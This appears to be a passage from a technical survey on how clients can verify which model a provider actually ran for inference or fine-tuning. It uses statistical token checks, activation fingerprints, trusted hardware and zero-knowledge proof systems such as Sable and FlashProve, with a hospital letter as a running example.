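The verifier would have picked "home". If the letter also has "home", the gap is zero. If it has "today", the gap is 5.30 − 5.25 = 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it has "early", the gap is 1.20, which is suspicious. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, about one honest token in a thousand had a gap above 0.12. With weights quantized to 4 bits, about one token in a hundred had a gap above 1.04.

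One large gap proves little, so the verifier caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly between honest runs, but a slightly altered model also produces the same token most of the time, so the check needs hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues report the results as AUC, short for area under the curve. If the verifier takes one random batch of tokens from an honest server and one from a dishonest server, AUC is the probability that the dishonest batch gets the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC can still come with too many false accusations, so they also give a stricter version that considers only thresholds flagging less than 1 percent of honest batches. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of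 their three models:

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The cache holds intermediate results that the model reuses from one token to the next. Storing it in 8 bits is a milder change than quantizing the weights to 4.)

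A single letter of 300 tokens is therefore good evidence about 4-bit weights but weak evidence about the cache. Even with 10,000 tokens, the check missed a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, because the honest runs in this test came from different types of GPU and varied more. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

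Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the model can process a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of checking at three to five times that of generation, while Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriLLM* that a check takes about 1 percent of the original generation time. The 1 percent figure probably applies to an answer generated alone, since a busy server generates answers more efficiently by working on many together.

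At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so anyone with an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues audited five services offering Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the unquantized model and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit version, as both companies advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means that the service differs from the reference in some way, but the auditor still has to find out how. A dishonest provider could also pass the audit by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

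To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the provider's sampling code and a seed for each answer. The client should choose the seed so that the provider can't try several. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. To check answers produced this way, a verifier would need a record of which tokens the large model accepted.

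### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Activations carry much more information than tokens, so a check that uses them needs less text. In Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider takes the activations at a token, a list a of several thousand numbers, and multiplies it by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and computes

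d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large d means the original activations also differed. With two tokens, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.9997, or 0.985 by the strict measure. With four tokens, both rounded to 1.0000. The method needs no sampling seed, but the provider must modify its software to save the fingerprints.

*TOPLOC*, an earlier method, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens. It encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial, or about 8 bytes per token. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold missed small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each case, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens, but Activation-DiFR needed 25 to 75 percent less data for the same accuracy.

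Both kinds of fingerprint show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the hospital's letter, then run the letter through the right model and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would have no financial motive to do this, because it would still have to run the expensive model. By their figures, however, processing a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, so the provider might still save money. Checking the tokens against the seed as well would expose the substitution.

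### Opening random paths through a recorded run

All these checks require the verifier to run the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, designed a scheme for a verifier who holds only a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model and commits to its trace, the list of all the activations, with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input. For each neuron j on the path, the provider reveals its activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The verifier checks that

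aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where φ is the fixed function that the neuron applies to its total input.

An earlier idea, checking single neurons at random, failed because similar models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass. A path always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at an input the client knows.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a trace, and the verifier took 12.44 milliseconds to check a path. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same machine. The new scheme's proof is about 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB with the weights the verifier needs.

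The speed comes from replacing cryptographic soundness with an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. They assume that two models with substantially different outputs also have different activations in many places, so a random path will almost certainly contain an inconsistency. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts and found differences in every layer, averaging about 0.013 in the first layer and 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces by optimization, but none of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

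This evidence covers the attacks they tried, and they leave open whether the check is secure against every way of cheating with a language model. A provider that altered a single neuron in a layer of 4,096 would escape a one-path check at least 4,095 times out of 4,096. The assumption is also of little help with a lightly quantized copy, whose outputs may hardly differ from the original's. Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection can be enough when a provider answers many requests and faces a heavy penalty if caught. That argument is reasonable for a company that wants to save money on every answer, but weaker for an attacker who needs to change only one answer.

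### Tests hidden in the request

Hiding a test in the request also avoids giving the verifier the weights. SVIP trains an extra task for the model, and the task's correct result depends on a secret that a trusted intermediary gives the client. Anchuri and colleagues note that each model needs its own training. The intermediary also has to keep replacing the secrets, because the provider could pose as a client to learn them.

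*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a test for clients who already encrypt their prompts so that the provider can compute on them without reading them. The client inserts three extra tokens at random positions, arranged so they don't affect the real prompt. It then compares the model's scores for these tokens with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. Honest runs differed from the list by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while one step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471. With a suitable list, the hospital could easily tell its fine-tuned model from the base model.

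The extra tokens add almost no overhead, but computing on encrypted prompts adds a lot. The version tested on Llama-2-7B was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof but still far slower than ordinary inference. The design also assumes public weights, so for a closed model, a trusted party with access to the weights would have to prepare the list.

### Who can check a closed model

The hospital can't re-run a closed model, which is the main objection to this approach. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for both DiFR methods. Many services also don't let clients set a seed. Opening random paths would let a developer avoid handing over all the weights at once, but each check reveals some of them, so the developer is unlikely to allow thousands of checks.

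An auditor with access from the provider could re-run the answers instead, but would also need the sampling code. The hospital would choose a seed for each request, keep every letter, and later send the auditor a random sample. Even if the sample included a letter from another model, the auditor would still have to recognise it, which is easy if that model is very different and hard if it is only slightly altered. The hospital would also have to trust the auditor with the patient records it would see.

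Wang, Qu and colleagues point out that if nearly all answers are honest, a paid verifier can save money by approving everything without checking. Their system requires verifiers to commit to the activations they computed and then reveal a random selection of them, which they can't do correctly without running the model.

A TEE can replace the auditor, as in AFTUNE. It re-runs the sampled letters and reports to the hospital only whether they passed. Cankaya's emulator, like Hawkeye, might eventually let AFTUNE require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance, once the emulator works for complete models on more types of GPU.

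A provider with enough protected GPUs, however, could generate every letter on them and give evidence for each one instead of a sample. Re-running in a TEE makes more sense for a provider whose existing GPUs lack protection. A client that doesn't trust the chip makers' attestation would do better with an auditor that re-runs the letters on its own machines.

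## Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital would need neither a chip maker's attestation nor an auditor who holds the weights. The provider produces the proof, and anyone with the published commitment can check it on an ordinary processor. The two main obstacles are that generating a proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, and that the proofs work on whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally run models in floating point.

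### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. The commitment must fix the weights and also let the provider show what the file contains at chosen points without sending all of it, and a plain hash of the file would do only the first. *Sable*, which describes a proof system of this kind in detail, encodes the weights with an error-correcting code and then builds a Merkle tree over the result. The code doubles the length of the data, and the encodings of any two different sets of values differ in at least half of their positions. A provider that uses other weights is therefore very likely to fail when it has to reveal a modest number of random positions.

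### Turning the model into whole numbers

The proof consists of equations between integers. Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, so designers replace the model with an integer version that has a single correct result.

Suppose two weights are 0.50 and −0.23. Multiplied by 128 and rounded, they become 64 and −29. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the integer version computes

64 · 3 + (−29) · 2 = 134,

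and dividing by 128 gives about 1.05, where the original weights give 1.04. Sable stores weights and the inputs to each matrix product as whole numbers from −127 to 127. It adds up the products exactly, then applies the scale and rounds by a fixed rule. Two honest runs then match bit for bit on any machine.

The equations hold modulo a prime p, so a dishonest provider could replace a number with a different one and still satisfy them. Modulo 101, for example, 110 and 9 are equal. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, avoid this by using primes far larger than any value in the model, but arithmetic with such large numbers is slow. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹, which fits in one machine word. A single sum in the model can reach 2²⁹, so Sable also has to prove that every value stays small enough not to wrap around.

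### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose the activations form a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights form a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that the product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple formula that gives its entries:

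A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k

B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, A(1, 0) = 3, the first entry in the second row. By the definition of a matrix product,

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) · B(0, y) + A(x, 1) · B(1, y).

If this is true for the four real entries, it is also true for every other x and y, so the verifier can test it at a random point. Working modulo 101, the two sides proceed as follows:

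1. The verifier picks x = 3 and y = 5. The formula for C gives 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101.
2. The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = A(3, k) · B(k, 5) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, which is again 65.
4. The verifier picks k = 4 and computes g(4) = 198, which is 97.
5. It checks that A(3, 4) · B(4, 5) = 11 · 18 = 198, which is also 97.

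Suppose the provider claims that the last entry of C is 51. The formula for C gains an extra xy, so step 1 gives 181, or 80 modulo 101. The correct polynomial adds up to 65 in step 3, so the provider must send a different one that adds up to 80. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of k, so at most 2 of the verifier's 101 choices would let the provider pass step 5. Sable draws these numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so the chance of passing this way is negligible.

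The last step needs only one value from A and one from B. The provider proves the value from B against the commitment to the weights. The value from A becomes a new claim about the output of the previous step in the model, and the provider proves that claim in the same way. This repeats back through the layers until it reaches the client's question.

A real matrix has thousands of columns. The protocol writes the column number in binary and handles one bit per round, so a matrix with 5,120 columns takes 13 rounds. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about mkn multiplications, but the provider's work in sumcheck grows only with mk + kn. Proving a large product therefore adds relatively little work to computing it.

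### Checking softmax with tables

Between the matrix products, the model applies functions that are hard to write as short polynomial equations, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Proof systems handle these functions with published tables that list the rounded result for each whole-number input. In Sable, the software subtracts each score from the highest one, looks up the exponential as a whole number between 0 and 1,024, adds the results and looks up a reciprocal to divide by the total.

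The provider then has to prove that every input and output it used is a genuine entry in the table. The method in Sable, called LogUp, first combines each pair into a single number aᵢ with the help of a random number. It then compares two sums:

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

The left side sums over the lookups, and the right side sums over the table entries v, where m(v) is the number of times the provider looked up v. If the table holds 2, 4 and 7 and the provider looks up 4, 7 and 4, both sides equal 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 7). If the provider uses a value that isn't in the table, such as 5, the left side contains 1/(Z − 5), which no term on the right can match. The verifier compares the two sums at a random Z.

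Wrapping could also hide the false value. If a provider used it exactly p times, its contribution to the sum would be p/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo p. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion and a proof for 4,096 tokens involves 108 billion lookups, so this attack would be possible if one sum covered them all. The system therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that uses 16-bit tables for softmax and similar functions. The tables changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. The system proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 KB.

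### Making the proof non-interactive

In the worked example, a verifier has to be present to choose x, y and k. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this requirement by having the provider hash everything it has sent so far and use the hash as the next random choice. If the provider alters C to suit a particular x and y, the hash changes, and so do x and y. The client can check the finished proof at any time by recomputing the hashes.

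A dishonest provider can still try many false proofs in private until one passes by luck, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. In Sable, that chance is about 2⁻¹⁰³, so a provider that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴³.

One proof can cover a whole answer because the software can process the question and the finished answer in a single pass, as with re-running.

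To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also mixes random numbers into the commitment and the values it reveals, so that neither leaks anything about the weights.

### Early systems

zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sumcheck with lookup tables and proved models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its often-quoted time of under 15 minutes per inference could suggest 15 minutes for each token. The figure covers a long sequence. According to *Sable*, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of Llama-2-13B on an A100, or about 0.39 seconds per token. It also needed 986 seconds to commit to the model, which the provider does only once.

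zkGPT, published in 2025, proved the much smaller GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a processor with 16 cores. Its designers don't state the number of tokens, so the time is hard to compare with zkLLM's. DeepProve, from 2026, aims to cover every token that a model generates in reply to a prompt.

Speeds still vary widely. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a preprint reporting 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. It also covers Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with alpha results. Those results used one H100 and integer matrix products, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

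### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the company had publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the weights, about 16 billion. The prover's work depends mainly on those active weights. It loads the model from ordinary memory one layer at a time, so it needs only a single 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of memory in the host machine. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had proved Maverick, and that it needed 14.3 hours for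 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main measurements, on one H100 with 24 processor cores:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Requests that one commitment can cover | About 16 million |
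| Proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together | 221 to 226 s, or about 111 tokens per second |
| Proving requests one at a time | About 17 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for one request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof, 24 threads | 17 s |
| Checking one proof, one thread | 21 s |

Proving one request alone takes about a minute. If the provider proves 24 requests in a batch, the client waits almost four minutes, but the provider uses far less GPU time per request. The client also downloads the commitment (about 6.5 MB) once.

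FlashProve hides the weights, so a developer could use it for a closed model. But one commitment can keep them hidden for at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, which gives the 16 million requests in the table. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days.

### What the team proved by machine

The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove three properties of the protocol. It is complete, meaning that an honest proof passes; sound, meaning that a false claim almost never passes; and zero-knowledge. According to Constantin, Anthropic wanted these checks partly because its model Claude had helped build the system, and Claude's design choices can be hard to audit.

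FlashProve has two verifiers. The slower one, written in Lean, serves as a reference because the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so a person still has to compare them.

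The prover has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false answer through, because the verifier decides whether to accept the proof. But a bug could make the prover choose random numbers badly and leak the weights, so the developer of a closed model has more reason to worry than the hospital.

### What one proof covers

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so many patient files would be too long. By default, a proof checks only one token, the one the model scores highest after the given text. The 111 tokens per second are therefore tokens the prover processes, most of which are context.

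A 300-token letter would need 300 default proofs. If each covered a full window, the proofs would take about 46 minutes on one H100 and take up 5.6 GB. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than checking that each token had the highest score.

FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so a provider that draws tokens at a higher temperature can't prove that it followed the agreed rule. The proof doesn't show that the reply is complete either, because a reply that the provider cut short passes verification as a shorter reply. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

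### What the 70-to-95-fold overhead measures

Anthropic reports that proving took about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, when the ordinary server was most efficient. The baseline is vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, with the total time divided among the GPUs.

Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which the model reads existing text, processing many tokens in parallel. The prover handles 111 tokens per second, so a ratio of 72 implies that each GPU in the baseline read about 8,000 tokens per second. Generating new tokens is slower. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a server could check finished text three to five times as fast as it could generate it. If the same held for Maverick, the overhead relative to generating the same number of tokens would be roughly 15 to 25, although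 the default setting certifies only one of those tokens.

The ratio also leaves out the prover's 24 processor cores and the one-time commitment. The commitment takes 39 minutes, which hardly matters when spread over millions of requests.

A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for every GPU that processes prompts. But it can produce a proof after sending the answer, so it only has to prove the answers that the hospital chooses to check. The hospital could collect letters for a month and then request proofs for a random sample, with the same odds of catching a false letter as in AFTUNE's checks. The provider would have to store the inputs, and the hospital would have to treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failed check.

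### Comparing the systems

*Sable* compares proving times per parameter and token, counting only active parameters for a mixture of experts. To get the time per token, multiply by the number of active parameters. For FlashProve this gives

0.56 × 10⁻¹² s × 16.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.009 s.

| System and model | Tokens proved together | GPU | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Seconds per token | Hides the weights |
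| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 30.2 | 0.39 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 0.56 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 | 0.023 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48 | 0.015 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.75 | 0.024 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 6.27 | 0.021 | No |

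(A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with 3.3 billion active parameters. The three Qwen2.5-32B rows are for a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights.)

Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from better hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many arithmetic cores as the A100 and runs them faster. Adjusting for the number of cores alone reduces Sable's lead on the dense model from 40-to-64-fold to 11-to-18-fold.

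Proving time also depends on context length. In attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Sable took 1.57 times as long for one sequence of 16,384 tokens as for four of 4,096. FlashProve avoids most of this extra work by stopping at 1,024 tokens, but it does other work to hide the weights.

Counting only active parameters can also be misleading. At 4,096 tokens, Sable's mixture of experts takes about nine times as long per active parameter as its dense model, but slightly less time per token. The work needed for attention and for committing to all 30.5 billion weights doesn't shrink when each token uses fewer experts.

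### The integer version and the served model

Song objects that all these systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, while commercial services run the floating-point version. If the two versions produce different tokens, an honest provider that answered in floating point cannot give a valid proof of its answer.

The versions differ often enough for this to matter. For FlashProve, the integer version's first choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. For Sable with Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 percent. Even at 6.8 percent, a 300-token letter would match throughout with a probability of only

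0.932³⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

if the differences were independent. The real chance is probably higher, because a model tends to be more certain about text it wrote itself. Still, a provider couldn't count on answering with one version and proving the other.

Song adds that a missing proof can leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on the model's hidden activations, so someone who sends enough questions and notes which answers come without a proof can learn something about those activations, even if every proof they receive is perfectly zero-knowledge.

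The objection doesn't apply to a provider that serves the integer version. The hospital would then get proofs of the answers it actually received, but those answers would come from a slightly different model than the one the developer tested.

### Serving the integer version exactly

Sable takes this approach. Its server generates the answer with the integer model, and the proof covers every rounding step, every token of the answer, the sampling and the stopping rule. The client sends a random number, and the server derives the sampling seed by hashing that number together with the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights. The provider therefore can't choose the seed, although it could refuse to answer until it gets one it likes.

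*Sable* measures what the integer version loses in accuracy. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Model | MMLU, 16-bit | MMLU, integer | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, integer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 81.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 80.4% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 78.0% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

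On Qwen2.5-32B, a common 8-bit floating-point version lost only 0.2 points on each test. More than a third of the integer version's extra perplexity came from storing attention's query and key inputs in 8 bits. The paper estimates that using 12 bits would make proofs take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384. FlashProve's team ran no tests of this kind, so how its integer version affects answer quality is less clear.

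The integer server is also slower. It took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, while the ordinary server SGLang took about 1.06 seconds with 8-bit floating point. Generating the proof took 92.5 seconds, 50 times as long as the integer server took to respond and about 90 times as long as SGLang took. At public GPU prices, the proof cost 6.4 cents. A client can check it in about 19 seconds on one processor core, but has to download 135 MiB.

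Occasionally a value grows too large for the integer format, and the server has to abandon the answer. With an open-weight model, the client can rerun the computation and confirm that an overflow was the reason.

Sable isn't suitable for closed models, because each proof reveals some of the weights. Its encoding stores each block of weights in 2²² pieces, and any half of them is enough to reconstruct the block. Every proof reveals 153 random pieces. After T proofs, an observer has collected about

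1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of them, which reaches one half after roughly 19,000 proofs. The proofs also reveal parts of the activations, so a provider can't prove several clients' requests together without exposing their text to one another.

An open-weight model has no secret weights to protect. Anyone can convert its public weights to integers and recompute the commitment, so the client doesn't have to trust whoever published it. The client must also see the full input, including any system prompt. Sable's designer plans an outer proof that would hide the weights and be smaller, but has built only parts of it.

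### Proving samples of the floating-point run

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to work with the model that a provider already serves. The server runs in floating point as usual and records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. After the server sends the answer, a background program commits to this record and proves a random sample of blocks and tokens. The design is meant to keep the weights, the hidden prompt and any hidden reasoning secret.

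The plan resembles AFTUNE's, with a zero-knowledge proof in place of the TEE. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of one block and tests whether the recorded output is within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate, so the allowance can be small. An honest provider can always produce a proof if its GPU software stays within the published limits.

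The number of samples depends on how much wrong computation the client will tolerate. If at least a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default σ = 0.5, this probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵ for 105 samples. Song assumes that a dishonest provider can try 2⁶⁴ versions of the record in private, which raises its chance of success to at most 2⁻⁴¹. There are three separate groups of 105 samples, so the total is 315. If the samples are chosen using random numbers from an outside source, the provider has fewer chances to retry, and a total of 153 samples is enough for a weaker guarantee that its chance of success is at most 2⁻²⁰.

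At the default setting, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. It can also replace just under half of the tokens. Song argues that realistic cheats exceed this limit. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the blocks wrong, and in one measurement, quantizing every matrix product put 68 percent of the computation outside the tolerance. A stricter count, which includes the blocks that feed into each output, raised that to 100 percent.

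This is a reasonable defence against a provider that swaps whole models to save money. It is much weaker against tampering, because a changed dose in a discharge letter affects only a few tokens. Lowering the limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times the proving work, and would still miss the changed dose. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope.

The measurements cover parts of the design. On five models, honest runs stayed within the rounding limits in all 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and in 1.96 million rows from other operations. Song wants an honest service to fail on at most about one answer in a million. The tests can't confirm a rate that low, because each proof checks hundreds of samples and even a tiny failure rate per sample would add up.

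The prover took 450 seconds on a GPU for Qwen3-0.6B, using 153 samples. The proof was 8 MiB, and the verifier caught all 14 forms of cheating tested. FlashProve takes about half as long for 24 requests to a model with 27 times as many active parameters. A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B during live serving took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one of the system's several kinds of proof and used public weights.

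Song hasn't yet completed the argument that proofs from the prover behind the 450-second result reveal nothing. A developer with a closed model would need that argument before using the prover. The system also doesn't yet fully hide a model's architecture type.

Long inputs create another gap because a provider can save computation by ignoring earlier tokens that receive very little attention, and the effect on the output may be no larger than ordinary rounding. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a program given the list of tokens to ignore in advance could skip 12 to 15 percent of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55 percent at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value from the attention step reduced the savings to 6 to 8 percent and 19 to 37 percent, respectively. A hospital that sends long patient files would therefore get weaker evidence that the model used the whole file.

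## Zero-knowledge proofs of a fine-tuning run

The proofs in the previous section start from a commitment to finished weights. They could show the hospital that a letter came from those weights, but not that the provider had trained them on the hospital's records for the agreed number of steps. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle cover the training too. The hospital would then need neither AFTUNE's TEE nor a second provider to repeat the job, and the weights would stay secret.

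### What training adds to the proof

To answer a question, the model runs only forward, from the input to the scores. Training adds a backward pass. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to get Y = XW. When the gradient G for Y arrives from the layer above, the software computes two more products:

G · Wᵀ, the gradient it passes to the layer below

Xᵀ · G, the gradient it uses to change W

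(The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) The proof therefore has to cover three large matrix products, where proving an answer requires one, and also the derivatives of functions such as softmax.

The optimizer adds more work. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight θ: m for its gradient g, and v for the square of the gradient. Each step computes

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

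θ′ = θ − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ.

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are the new averages corrected for starting at zero, and the other symbols are constants from the agreed settings. The square root and the division are awkward to express as equations between whole numbers, so they need lookup tables.

Each proof also has to start from the weights and averages that the provider committed to at the end of the previous step. Otherwise, the provider could choose a new starting point each time and prove 18,750 correct steps that don't form one continuous run.

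Finally, the proof has to cover how the provider chose the data. Showing that each record belongs to the hospital's dataset isn't enough, because the provider could train on the same 16 records at every step. The hospital and the provider need to agree on a rule for drawing batches, and the provider has to prove that it followed the rule.

### What LoRA saves and what it leaves

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the frozen W. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, using rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the optimizer's equations apply to 0.4 percent as many numbers. The provider can also skip the product Xᵀ · G for every matrix without an adapter, and it has to commit to the frozen weights only once.

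But the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, so the proof must cover the forward pass and much of the backward pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the time to prove one LoRA step at about a thousand times the time to run it.

Part of this work comes from the frozen weights, because at every step the provider has to prove the values that sumcheck takes from them against its commitment. Xia and colleagues found that this part of the work hardly changed as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the part for activations and other intermediate values increased. Shorter records would therefore reduce the total work by less than their length suggests.

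Memory is another limit. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory, summed across all layers. The job fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. In their tests, a 13-billion-parameter job ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU.

### From Kaizen to VeriLoRA

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves that a committed model came from gradient descent on a committed dataset. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of iterations in advance. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving every iteration makes the prover's work grow in proportion to the length of the run.

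LoRA brought much larger models within reach. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, described a system that they later renamed VeriLoRA. It proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update of a LoRA step, while hiding both the weights and the training data. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one 80 GB A100. These are the fastest and slowest results:

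| Model | Proving one step | Making the commitments | Size of the commitments | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 122 s | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.9 s |
| OPT-13B | 249 s | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.7 s |

Liao and colleagues don't give a separate size for the proof itself.

Most of the method carries over from zkLLM, with additions for the backward pass. For example, the provider must prove that one matrix is the transpose of another. The verifier picks a random number α, and the provider combines each entry x of the claimed transpose with the matching entry y of the original as x + αy. If x and y are equal, the result is x(1 + α), which a published table lists for every permitted x. With α = 10, the pair 7 and 7 gives 77, which is in the table, while the pair 7 and 8 gives 87, which is not.

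Liao and colleagues measured a simpler step than an ordinary one. The batch held one record, while the hospital's job uses 16. The adapters changed only one matrix per layer, the value projection in the attention block, and the update used plain gradient descent, so the proof didn't have to cover AdamW's averages. The provider draws each batch from the dataset, but the protocol doesn't prove how it does so. A run of many steps also produces many separate proofs.

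### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that addresses each of these gaps. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting model, a hash of the settings, and the root of a Merkle tree over the dataset. Each leaf of the tree is a hash of one question, its answer, and details such as its source and licence.

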